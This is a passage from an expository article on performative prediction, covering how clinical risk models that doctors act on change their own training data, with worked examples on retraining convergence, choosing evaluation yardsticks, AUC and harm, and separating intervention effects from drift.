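If εβ/γ is below 1, a unique stable model exists, and each refit multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. In the convergent example, raising the score by 10 points lowers the outcome rate by 4 points, so ε is 0.4. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so εβ/γ is also 0.4, which is the size of the slope of h. A starting gap of 14 points falls below half a point after four refits. In the two-group example, no finite ε exists, because moving a prediction from 20% to 20.1% changes the group's risk by 25 points.

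Perdomo and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails if any of these requirements is dropped. For example, if the loss is linear in θ, and so not strongly convex, refitting can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. But the condition is sufficient for convergence, not always necessary. They simulated loan applicants using 18,357 records from a credit dataset, letting people adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Repeated risk minimisation settled within a few rounds when people could adjust only a little, and swung back and forth when they could adjust a lot. They also tested a method that takes one small step per round instead of refitting fully. It converged at the weaker feedback strengths they tried, even though none of the strengths met the theorem's condition for that method.

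Unlimited data is the least realistic of the assumptions. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove for a simple model that refitting never fully converges if every round supplies the same number of records, because each round adds new sampling error. When their formula is applied roughly to the convergent example with 1,000 patients a round, the score fluctuates indefinitely by about 1.7 points around 35.7%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice people stop refitting once the changes fall below a chosen threshold. If that threshold were smaller than these fluctuations, they would keep refitting in response to noise.

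### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces. In this literature, an optimal model is the one with the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it produces itself. Only the second definition takes into account how the data would change if a different model were in use.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the predicted chance of heads is ½ + θX, and the prediction pushes the coin in the predicted direction. Suppose the actual chance of heads is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX. The stable θ is 0.25, which gives a prediction of 75% when X is 1, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. The optimal θ is one third, which gives a prediction of 83% when X is 1, though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because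 exaggerating the coin's bias makes the coin more predictable, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

So "optimal" refers to prediction error, not directly to anyone's welfare. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same incentive for yes-or-no outcomes. When predictions are self-fulfilling, the optimal model gives biased predictions and pushes outcomes towards the extremes. In the paper's one-round version, a naive refit that starts from equilibrium does neither, although its error is higher. When predictions are self-defeating, as in preventive medicine, the naive refit is more biased than the optimal model and moves outcomes further.

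*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that an optimal model can also exist where no stable one does, using an example much like the 1, 0, 1, 0 trap. In the two-group example, a model predicting 21% and 10% would have a Brier score of 0.111 on its own data, better than Sharp's 0.140. The 21% scores well because it is the closest prediction to the 15% risk under treatment that still triggers treatment. It is not an estimate of that risk or of the 40% risk without the model. A naive refit would immediately replace this model with Refitted.

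How far apart the two kinds of model can be depends on what the feedback changes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they are close when feedback is weak and the loss is strongly convex. Kabra and Patel look at a numerical outcome whose mean moves by μ, and whose spread moves by σ, for each unit of change in the model. If only the mean moves, the stable model is also optimal. If the spread moves too,

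extra loss of the stable model = optimal loss × σ² / (1 − μ)².

With μ and σ both at 0.5, the stable model's loss is twice the optimal model's, and the gap grows without limit as μ approaches 1. Kabra and Patel call stable models "fixed points of retraining". They think "stable" could be misleading, because retraining is only one way to reduce a model's loss on its own data. They also show that retraining reaches the optimal model if a suitable penalty on large parameters is added, but they concede that choosing the penalty requires a good estimate of the feedback.

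In the convergent example, the stable and optimal scores are close, at 35.7% and 38.9%, and their squared errors differ by less than 0.002. Both scores are more than 11 points below the 50% risk without the model. For someone who needs to know these patients' risk without treatment, the choice between the two scores matters much less than the fact that neither estimates that risk.

### When the model's influence is strong

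The guarantees so far depend on limited feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a simple change to the refitting can do without that limit, if the response is linear. Hardt assumes that

average outcome = s(X) + β × (the deployed prediction for X).

Here s(X) is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence, and β is now the strength of the feedback. In the convergent example, s is 50% and β is −0.4. If the analyst adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the squared error, each refit gives

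new prediction = (s(X) + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

Unless it starts at its limit, repeated refitting converges if and only if |β| < 1 + δ. Without a penalty, β must lie between −1 and 1, but a large enough penalty makes refitting converge however strong the feedback is. The predictions settle at s(X) / (1 + δ − β), a fixed multiple of the stable signal, so they rank people correctly but their values are wrong.

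If only the ranking matters, as when a website orders videos, the analyst can instead rescale all the predictions to a standard overall size after each refit. Hardt proves that this finds the right ranking no matter how strong the feedback is, as long as it is positive, meaning that a higher prediction raises the outcome. In Hardt's illustration, a click depends 90% on where the site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, and repeated refitting still ends up ranking by quality. Progress is slow, since the bound on the error shrinks by a tenth per round and takes about 22 rounds to fall tenfold. The result does not cover the two-group example, where the feedback is preventive and therefore negative.

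A more serious problem for clinical use follows from Hardt's own extension to feedback that differs between people. Suppose the convergent example also includes a second group, with a 45% risk that treatment cannot change. Its score settles at 45%, while the first group's settles at 35.7%. Refitting has ranked the group that treatment can't help above the group that it can, although the first group's risk without the model is higher. A penalty of more than 2.6 would restore the order by pushing both scores down to about 12% or lower, but doctors would then treat hardly anyone.

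Hardt also offers a way to calculate and remove the effect of the feedback. Under the linear assumption, three successive predictions are enough to recover both β and the stable signal, even though the feedback has distorted the models that made them. In the convergent example, the predictions are 30%, 38% and 34.8%. The first change is 8 points and the second is −3.2, so β is −3.2 / 8 = −0.4. The stable signal, which is the risk without the model, is then 38% + 0.4 × 30% = 50%.

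This result depends heavily on the straight-line assumption. The same calculation for Sharp, Refitted and Sharp again, with high-risk predictions of 40%, 15% and 40%, gives β = −1 and a stable signal of 55%, when the true figure is 40%. Hardt notes that if the environment or people's response changes between rounds, the ratio no longer isolates β. Sampling error is a further problem, because the changes between successive models shrink as the models converge.

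Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier versions wrote. Suppose each round's training text is a mixture of real text and the latest model's output. With unlimited text and perfect fitting, each round multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by the share of synthetic text. If 10% of the text is real, the distance falls by a tenth per round and approaches zero. It still approaches zero if the real share shrinks over time, as long as the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. With no real text, the model does not change.

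If the developer keeps all the old text and adds new text each round, the model converges far more slowly. When real text makes up 10% of each addition, halving the distance takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. The model still converges, which is some reassurance that training on synthetic text need not end in collapse. But this result assumes unlimited text, so it leaves out an important cause of collapse, which is that a finite sample can miss rare phrases and the next model then never learns them.

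The language-model result does not apply to risk scores. Synthetic text copies the model, so any steady supply of real text eventually corrects it. But treatment prompted by a high risk score makes the predicted outcome less likely, so mixing in records from patients the model has not influenced corrects the score only partly. If such patients supplied 10% of the records in the convergent example, the score would settle at 36.8% instead of 35.7%.

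### Whether to aim for a stable model

A stable model has practical advantages. Nobody needs to refit it until something else changes, and Liley and colleagues point out that people will generally trust a model more if its predictions don't jump at every update. If a hospital's model scored the same kind of patient at 4% one year and 43% the next, doctors would soon ignore it. Retraining can also reach stability without anyone knowing how people respond to predictions. *Performative Prediction made practical* argues that organisations often prefer plain retraining because finding the optimal model requires learning how the data would change under other models. It adds that trying several models on different populations just to learn this would be highly unethical.

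Stability guarantees only that a model's predictions match the outcomes they help produce. Liley and colleagues prove that a stable score need not minimise harm, even among scores that take the same resources to act on. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that even perfectly calibrated predictions can be suboptimal when they influence outcomes. Calibration also removes the errors that would alert an analyst. While Sharp and Refitted were alternating, each was off by 25 points on the data it produced, which a careful analyst would have noticed. In the convergent example, the settled model passes every check on its own data.

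The settled model's score of 35.7% depends on the doctors' treatment decisions as much as on the patients. If a second hospital adopted the model for identical patients but treated only those with scores above 40%, it would treat none of them, and half would have the outcome.

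## Deciding what the model should be measured against

Whether Refitted improves on Sharp depends on what an evaluator measures them against. The evaluator can compare their predictions with the risk people would face without the model, or with the risk they face while the model is in use. The evaluator can also set aside the accuracy of the predictions and measure what happens to people once doctors act on those predictions.

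In the two-group example, 125 events (cases of the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent) occur in a round with Sharp, and 250 occur in a round with Refitted. Flat predicts 25% for everyone, which is above the treatment threshold, so doctors treat all 1,000 people. The low-risk group gains nothing from treatment, so the total is 125, the same as with Sharp.

| Model | Rank against the risk without the model | Rank on the data gathered under Sharp | People treated | Events |
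|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1st | 3rd | 500 | 125 |
| Flat | 2nd | 2nd | 1,000 | 125 |
| Refitted | 3rd | 1st | 0 | 250 |

Refitted has the best Brier score on the data gathered under Sharp, and a hospital that chose it for that reason would double the number of events.

Sharp and Flat lead to the same number of events, but Flat leads doctors to treat 500 more people. To tell them apart, the measure must also count the harm of treatment. If treating one person is as bad as c events, the total harm is 125 + 500c with Sharp, 125 + 1,000c with Flat and 250 with Refitted. Sharp beats Flat if treatment does any harm. It beats Refitted if c is below 0.25, meaning that treating four people is less bad than one event. Liley and colleagues handle the same trade-off with a budget. In their version, a score that people act on should lead to the fewest events for a fixed total cost of intervention.

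### The risk without the model

The risk without the model is the natural yardstick for deciding whom to treat. Chen and colleagues adopt it for models that predict readmission, because a hospital with a limited number of check-in calls wants to know which patients would be readmitted without a call. Replacing the model or changing how doctors respond to it does not change this risk, so an evaluator can use it to compare models from different years, as long as there has been no drift.

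Risk under usual practice has two drawbacks as a target: nobody can observe it once every doctor receives the scores, and usual practice normally includes some treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate the second drawback with a model that predicted death from pneumonia. Its developers hoped that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had been giving them effective intensive care. Its predictions were correct under usual practice, but using them to send those patients home would have been dangerous. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the problem. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during follow-up, so some people may look low-risk because similar people later started treatment.

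Van Geloven and colleagues therefore want developers to state the treatment decision in advance and predict the risk under each option, such as starting or not starting a drug. Comparing treated and untreated patients in the records is not enough to estimate these risks. For example, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease predicts a five-year risk of 11% for one woman if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. This is probably because people who take the medication have a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out.

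Risks under a given treatment are also hard to check. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes one method, which reweights the patients who followed the treatment plan in question. The method assumes that every kind of patient had some chance of following the plan and that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. The data in the paper's example did not support either assumption.

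A doctor can't use untreated risk alone to tell who will benefit from treatment, even if the estimate is perfect. Balcarcel and colleagues compare two patients who are both likely to die. One has end-stage heart failure and can't have a transplant, so ECMO may be futile. The other has already had a transplant, and ECMO might help. A perfectly accurate model would give both patients similar scores. Sharp avoids this problem only because the high-risk people in the two-group example are also the ones whom treatment helps.

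### The risk under the model in use

A hospital deciding how many beds to keep free needs to know the risk under the model its doctors are using. While doctors act on Sharp, about 125 of the 1,000 people will have the event. Refitted's predictions add up to 125 and Sharp's to 250, so Refitted is the better model for planning beds, provided the hospital uses it only for that and the doctors keep using Sharp.

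Telling patients what to expect is a similar purpose. Liley and colleagues consider naive retraining appropriate when nobody intervenes on the basis of the score. Their example is a EuroSCORE model, which predicts death after heart surgery, used only to inform patients. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that others have suggested using EuroSCORE to decide whether to operate. Its developers had data only on people who had the operation, so it can't predict what would happen to a patient without surgery.

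Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, think the warnings about ordinary prediction models have gone too far. They object to an earlier article's conclusion that any non-causal model "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". In their view, such a model is meant to give a person's probability of an outcome from the facts on record, not to show what would happen if somebody changed one of those facts. That is a fair defence of the bed forecast, but it is much weaker when the reader can change the probability, because the probability then depends on what the reader usually does.

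The risk under the model in use also changes whenever the model, the threshold or the treatment does, including when Sharp is replaced with the model that estimated that risk. Liley and colleagues discuss a way round this, which they call successive adjuvancy. Doctors keep the old score, act on it, and then consult the new one to see what risk is left. Used this way, Refitted would correctly show that the high-risk group's remaining risk is 15%, below the threshold for further treatment. Over many rounds, though, interventions could accumulate with no limit on their cost.

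### The results of the decisions

Event counts measure what the hospital cares about, but they depend on the doctors' treatment threshold as well as the model. If the doctors lowered their threshold from 20% to 12%, they would treat exactly the same people with Refitted as with Sharp, and there would be the same 125 events. At a threshold of 45%, doctors using Sharp would treat no one, and there would be 250 events.

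Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, therefore attach the result to a whole strategy g. A strategy specifies whether the doctor consults the model's recommendation, how the doctor responds, and whether the patient actually gets the treatment the doctor decided on. Its value is

V(g) = E[Yᵍ],

the average outcome if the whole population received care under g. "Model-guided care" is too vague to be a strategy. Yang and colleagues distinguish four versions of it, according to whether doctors follow recommendations strictly or modify them, and whether all the intended treatments take place or only some.

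The number of events depends on which recommendations doctors follow, not just on the share they follow. Suppose they follow Sharp for 900 of the 1,000 people. Events rise from 125 to 150 if the 100 exceptions are high-risk people whom they leave untreated, but stay at 125 if the exceptions are low-risk people whom they treat anyway. A good result at one hospital may therefore not carry over to another that uses the same model and threshold.

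Judging a score by results can also favour one that is badly wrong as a prediction. Liley and colleagues show this with a population in which half the people have an untreated risk of 27% and the other half 73%. Doctors can lower a modifiable risk factor, and they lower it more when the score is higher, at a cost proportional to the reduction. Repeated refitting settles on stable scores of 23% and 63%, which match the risks after doctors act on them, and the overall event rate is 42.8%. Scores of 0% and 100% cost the same to act on and give an event rate of 42.3%, although they are far from the resulting risks of 27% and 58%. Acting on them spends the whole budget on the high-risk half, where it prevents more events, whereas acting on the stable scores spends about 30% of it on the low-risk half.

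Intervention prevents 72 events per 1,000 people with the stable score and 77 with the other. The gap is small, at about 5 events per 1,000 people, or about 7% of the events prevented. Liley and colleagues chose the numbers for a proof, so they aren't an estimate of how much a real hospital would lose by using a stable score.

Liley and colleagues also prove that if an organisation can freely choose both the score and the response to it, the best achievable result is the same as in a resource-allocation problem with no risk score. Estimating risk accurately is then only one way to decide who gets the resources.

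### What a change in AUC says about harm

Measuring results takes time and a fair comparison, ideally from a randomised trial, so many organisations monitor accuracy instead. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring that American and European drug regulators describe also seems to focus on predictive performance. The same researchers worked out when such monitoring would miss harm.

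They call a model "harmful" to a group if the group's outcomes are worse after deployment than before. They call it "self-fulfilling" if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. A model that is self-fulfilling in this technical sense can be beneficial.

Their main example is the cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours. It used to treat all its end-stage patients, but experts advised treating fewer because of the side effects. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. In this example, radiotherapy helps only against fast-growing tumours.

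In an invented example, 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with it and 20% without it. The new policy leads to 100 more deaths within six months, but a monitoring report would show an improvement because the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

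Van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight cases, according to what the model predicts, what doctors did before and how the AUC changed. They fit into four rows:

| Predicted outcome, and whom doctors now treat | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, such as a heart attack; those at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Bad; those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
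| Good, such as survival; those with the best prognosis | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Good; those with the best prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls when they move closer together, and only one group's treatment has changed. Sharp belongs in the top row, since its AUC fell because patients benefited, and the cancer centre belongs in the bottom row.

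If treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUC cannot fall. This is true whether the clinic has started treating the healthier patients, which helps them, or stopped treating the sicker ones, which harms them. It also holds whatever the AUC was beforehand, so even thorough validation on historical data does not protect against the harm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested whether this kind of harm requires extreme conditions by calculating the AUC before and after deployment for many combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect. They plotted only the combinations in which treatment was beneficial on average. They found harmful self-fulfilling models even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Because the researchers chose the combinations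 themselves, the results don't show how often real models are harmful and self-fulfilling.

### How far the AUC table can be trusted

The table depends on four strong assumptions: there is one feature with two values, doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody, the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues need the first three in their proof to ensure that exactly one group's treatment changes. They leave features with more values and earlier policies that treated only some patients to future work.

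A fall in AUC meant benefit for Sharp, but it can accompany harm when the earlier policy was mixed. Suppose doctors had been treating a random half of each group, and that treatment cuts the high-risk group's risk from 40% to 30% and the low-risk group's from 20% to 5%. They then start treating everyone in the high-risk group and no one in the low-risk group. With 500 people in each group, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.57, and events rise from about 238 to 250.

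This limitation is serious for anyone updating a model, because the earlier policy is usually the old model's, which treats some people and not others. When Refitted replaces Sharp, the AUC of the model in use rises from 0.56 back to 0.70 while events double, and no row of the table covers that change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, when nobody evaluated it properly beforehand.

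Their result on calibration holds up better. A model that is calibrated before deployment predicts each group's risk under the old policy. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same predictions also match the risks under the new policy, so no group's risk has changed. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the treatment makes no difference to it. With more than two groups, some people could gain while others lose, because people who share a prediction may react to treatment in opposite ways. But the average outcome at each predicted level and the total number of events would stay the same.

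Such a model can be useful for treatment decisions if treatment has harms or expenses, so van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is not. Suppose a hospital had been treating all 1,000 people in the two-group example. A model fitted to its records would predict risks of 15% and 10%, and with a treatment threshold of 12%, doctors would stop treating the low-risk group. The model would be calibrated before and after the change, the number of events would stay at 125, and 500 people would avoid a treatment that did nothing for them.

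### Estimating prevented events from old records

Before anyone uses a model, developers often want to know how many events it would prevent. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, examine what old records can contribute to that estimate. They assume that the records are unaffected by the intervention the model will trigger.

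A true positive is a person whom the model would have flagged and who went on to have the event. An alert can prevent only events that would otherwise have followed it, so the number of true positives is the most that the model could prevent. To get an actual estimate, the developer has to assume that treatment multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor ρ. Then

events prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives,

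and the model with more true positives prevents more events, even if nobody knows ρ. The assumption fails if some of the people at highest risk are too ill for treatment to help.

It also fails in the two-group example. Using either model prevents 125 events, even though Sharp has 200 true positives and Flat has 250 in records from before any model was in use. Treatment multiplies the high-risk group's risk by 0.375 but leaves the low-risk group's risk unchanged. Flat's extra 50 true positives are all in the low-risk group, so treatment prevents none of those events.

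Records collected while a model is in use don't even give an upper limit on the number of events it can prevent. When Sharp is in use, only 75 of the people it flags have the event, but using it prevents 125 events. An analyst who took 75 as the most Sharp could prevent would undervalue it, because the records don't count the events it prevented.

For models that issue a new prediction every hour, the way of counting matters even more. Schuler and colleagues simulated patients whose condition could worsen over 20 time points, with a treatment that often failed if it came late. They tried four alert thresholds and ran a simulated trial with 1,000 patients per arm. A common method labels every time point a success or failure depending on whether an event follows within a fixed period. That method gave 324 true positives at the 0.4 threshold and 289 at the 0.2 threshold. In the trial, alerts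 at 0.4 prevented 74 events, while alerts at 0.2 prevented 606 because they came early enough for treatment to work.

Schuler and colleagues recommend counting only each patient's first alert and treating any later event as potentially preventable. This gave upper limits of 702 preventable events at the 0.2 threshold and 348 at the 0.4 threshold. These limits ranked the thresholds correctly, but the second was still almost five times the number of events prevented. If the records do contain the intervention, Schuler and colleagues advise directly estimating what each way of allocating it would achieve. They consider risk prediction the wrong framework for such alerts.

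### Naming the yardstick before the comparison

*The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of Covid-19 models, argues that each research question matches only one analysis strategy, and that any other will overestimate or underestimate the risk. Even the definition of the outcome can cause a mismatch. A model that predicts "death or intensive care" gives high scores both to patients who are close to death and to patients whom doctors were already prioritizing for an intensive care bed.

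Such mismatches are common in some fields. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO patients. All 58 used data only from people who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

An evaluator should therefore write down the yardstick before computing any score, along with the decision the model is meant to support, the threshold, and the baseline care for the comparison. Otherwise, the evaluator could make either Sharp or Refitted win by choosing the yardstick after seeing the scores. If the hospital wants to know whom to treat next year, the yardstick should be either the risk without the model or the number of events at a stated cost of treatment. In that case, Refitted's better Brier score on this year's records is not a reason to adopt it.

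## Finding out why measured performance changed

Suppose a hospital replaces its model, and a year later the new model's error is higher than the old one's used to be. This could have any of three causes, which the hospital can't distinguish from a single error figure. The new fitting method may be worse. Doctors may have acted on the old model's predictions and prevented many of the outcomes that the new model needed to learn from. Or the patients may have changed for reasons unrelated to any model, which is called drift. The hospital should return to the old method in the first case, stop refitting on the latest records in the second, and refit on them in the third.

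### Comparing methods on the same data

The old model's past error and the new model's present error come from different methods and different data. Liley and colleagues advise removing one of these differences before drawing any conclusion. The analyst refits the old method on the latest round's data, then scores both models against the same reference, the risk without the model. Fitting both methods to the earlier round's data and scoring them the same way completes a two-by-two table of methods and data.

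Their counterexample, in which doctors act on a crude step model before an analyst fits a logistic regression, gives three of the four errors. The fourth, for the step model refitted to the new data, follows from their set-up. After the doctors intervene, the average risk is about 44% among people whose features sum to more than zero and 65% among everyone else. The refitted step model predicts those two values, which differ from the original risks by about 0.33 on average.

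| Mean absolute error against the original risk | Fitted to data from before any model was in use | Fitted to data shaped by the step model |
|---|---|---|
| Step model (old method) | 0.124 | about 0.33 |
| Logistic regression (new method) | 0.056 | 0.215 |

Logistic regression has the lower error in both columns, and only the method differs within a column. Across each row, where only the data change, the error rises by at least 0.16. The interventions therefore caused the decline in performance, and the analyst should keep logistic regression and look for better data.

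The left column is better for comparing the methods, because a method can score worse in the right column by learning the altered risks too well. The refitted step model reproduces the reversed ranking that the doctors created, whereas with plenty of data the refitted logistic regression would predict about 54% for nearly everybody, which is uninformative but less wrong. So if a new method scores better on the old data but worse on the new, it may have learned the altered risks more accurately, or it may suit the current patients less well.

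A new method with the larger error in both columns is probably worse, at least with that amount of data. If all four errors are large, the analyst may have too few records, or the records may lack something important. Liley and colleagues warn that when unrecorded features strongly affect the outcome, it is much harder to tell whether the model, the interventions or a shortage of data caused the poor performance.

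### What a test set from the same round hides

The check depends on the reference. An ordinary test set from the latest round rewards closeness to the altered risks, and the same four models score very differently against those:

| Model | Error against the original risk | Error against the altered risk |
|---|---|---|
| Step model, earlier data | 0.124 | 0.38 |
| Logistic regression, earlier data | 0.056 | about 0.33 |
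| Step model, new data | about 0.33 | about 0.16 |
| Logistic regression, new data | 0.215 | 0.197 |

When error is measured against the altered risk, refitting seems to have helped both methods, and the crude step method seems to be the better one. For logistic regression, the real error almost quadrupled, but performance on a large test set from the same round would have appeared to improve. This is the hidden decline that Liley and colleagues warn about. Running the two-by-two check on an ordinary test set would only make the wrong answer more convincing.

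### Intervention or drift

Nothing drifted in the counterexample, so only the interventions can explain the rise within each row. In a real population, drift would also make models fitted to different rounds disagree. The two causes can still be separated if the reference comes from the current round, because they affect different columns. Interventions distort the new data, so the new fit is wrong while the old one remains correct. Drift has the opposite effect, because it makes the old fit out of date.

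In the two-group example, the old fit predicts 40% for the high-risk group. Three histories could lie behind a much lower rate in the latest records:

| What happened | Rate in the records | Rate in the holdout group | Error of the old fit | Error of the new fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors acted on Sharp | 15% | 40% | 0 points | 25 points |
| The disease became milder and nobody acted | 15% | 15% | 25 points | 0 points |
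| The disease became milder and doctors acted | 11% | 30% | 10 points | 19 points |

The first two histories produce identical records, so no analysis of the recorded outcomes alone can distinguish them. In the third, the untreated risk falls to 30% and treatment still cuts it by the same proportion. Neither fit is right in that case, and fitting a model to people whom the predictions had not affected would be better than choosing the less wrong fit.

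Long-lasting treatment makes it harder to tell population drift from changes the model caused. Liley and colleagues assume that every round starts with similar patients, either because the model only redistributes a fixed amount of care or because the effects of treatment wear off. They note that the 2019 analysis by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh did not make this assumption. If doctors put people on blood pressure drugs because of this year's scores, many of those people will begin next year healthier. A holdout group chosen next year will include some of them, so the population will appear to have drifted when the model caused the change. Comparing people by how long they have been outside the model's influence would help, but only if someone has recorded this.

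### A simulation on intensive-care records

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, tested repeated retraining on real hospital records. They had data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. For their main retraining result, they divided one system's intensive-care admissions by date into ten equal intervals and trained a model on one interval to predict death. They then simulated its use in the next interval. For a fixed share of the patients the model had correctly flagged, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if doctors had responded to the alarm and saved the patient. After that, they retrained the model and moved on to the next interval.

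When the share was 5%, one refit lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. The alarm threshold was always set to catch 90% of deaths. Specificity, the proportion of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms among 900 survivors would rise from 504 to 657. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three refits.

The loss is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and part of it comes from the study's design. Vaid and colleagues scored the model on data that included the altered outcomes, so a patient saved by an alarm counted as a false alarm. This lowered the model's score even if it predicted untreated risk as well as before.

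They also changed 1% of the true negatives from survival to death, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had classified them as low-risk. True negatives are numerous, so even 1% of them can add almost as many deaths as the simulation removes. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, a model that catches 90% of deaths with a specificity of 0.44 has 90 true positives and 396 true negatives. The simulation would remove four or five deaths and add about four. The added deaths are all among patients whom the model ranked low, where they lower the AUC most. Catching 90% of deaths then requires a lower threshold, which reduces specificity.

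Another of their results suggests that this simulated neglect mattered. Averaged over all the refits, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no effect on care, 0.48 when alarms prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, and 0.41 when they prevented 50%. The first drop was 12 points and the second only 7. Neglect has the same rate at every setting except possibly the baseline, which Vaid and colleagues equate with laboratory conditions. If the baseline has no neglect, adding it would produce this pattern. The pattern would also appear if a little contamination does most of the harm. Scoring the refitted models on the original outcomes, which a simulation still has, would have distinguished these explanations.

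The study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) gives the published loss of specificity after retraining as 9 to 39 percent. The upper figure matches the preprint, where specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39 percent (17 percentage points). ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) counts 130,000 admissions, whereas the preprint counts patients. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes such models as potential victims of their own success. That fits the prevented deaths, but the fall in performance also comes partly from added deaths, so it does not measure success.

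A second experiment by Vaid and colleagues shows that a model's measured performance can change because a different model changed the outcomes. They simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alarms prevented the outcome, 185 of those deaths became survivals. The new model's AUC was then 0.83 instead of 0.86, and its specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63, although nobody had ever used it. An analyst who checked only the mortality model's history would find no intervention and might well conclude that the patient population had changed.

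Predictions can also go out of date within a single patient's stay. In a third experiment, doctors used both models at once, and acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition enough to invalidate the other. Each model made 23,053 predictions. About 260 predictions became invalid when doctors acted on 10% of correct predictions, and about 12,800 when they acted on 75%. A monitoring team in a hospital with several models therefore needs to know when each model made its predictions and what staff did after each one.

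### Checking whether doctors acted

Treatment records offer some help when there is no holdout group. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians nearly always do, the model's apparent inaccuracy may be a sign of success and a reason to use it more widely, as in the paper's hypothetical sepsis alert. However, the paper gives no data for its intensive-care examples, and high adherence proves little by itself, because doctors might consistently give a useless treatment while the disease happens to be getting milder.

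Differences in adherence are more informative. If one ward treats 80% of the high-risk group in the two-group example and another treats 20%, the outcome rates will be 20% and 35%. If the disease has become milder and treatment does nothing, the rates will fall by the same amount in both wards. A larger fall where doctors follow the model more closely therefore suggests that intervention is the cause. This isn't conclusive, because a ward that follows the model closely may also have different patients or better nursing.

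An organisation that investigates only when performance drops will miss some problems. In Balcarcel and colleagues' ECMO example, nothing looks wrong because the deaths confirm the prediction, and the harmful models that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe keep a good AUC. The organisation should therefore also check treatment patterns when performance holds steady or improves.

### Monitoring the untreated patients

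A more formal method uses patients whom doctors gave only standard care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, consider models that predict what will happen under standard care alone. These patients' outcomes can still be compared with the predictions. If they continue to match while overall performance falls, intervention is the more likely cause. If they stop matching, the more likely cause is drift, or a faulty update if someone has changed the model.

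Feng and colleagues track the outcome rate among untreated patients at each level of predicted risk. This is a form of calibration, and it doesn't depend on how many patients at each level go untreated. Pooling the untreated patients and computing an AUC or an error rate would not work, because doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated, and whom they leave untreated changes as their trust in the model changes.

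Their tool is a cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control. Suppose untreated patients all have an expected risk of 40%. Each event adds 0.6 to a running total and each non-event subtracts 0.4. While the actual risk stays at 40%, the total fluctuates around zero, typically ending within about 5 of it after 100 patients. If the actual risk drops to 15%, the total falls by 0.25 per patient on average, and after 100 patients it is about 25 below zero.

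With several predictors and a logistic model, the quantity on the chart is

C(t) = the largest value, over all starting points s up to t, of ‖Σ (Yᵢ − pᵢ)Zᵢ‖,

where the sum runs over untreated patients from s to t. Yᵢ is the patient's outcome and pᵢ is the risk expected if nothing has changed. Zᵢ contains the model's prediction and any other recorded factors that the analyst includes, and the double bars turn the resulting list of totals into a single size. The chart takes the largest value over all starting points because nobody knows when a change began. To set the alarm limit, Feng and colleagues simulate many sequences in which nothing changes and choose a limit that only a small proportion of them, such as 10%, would ever cross.

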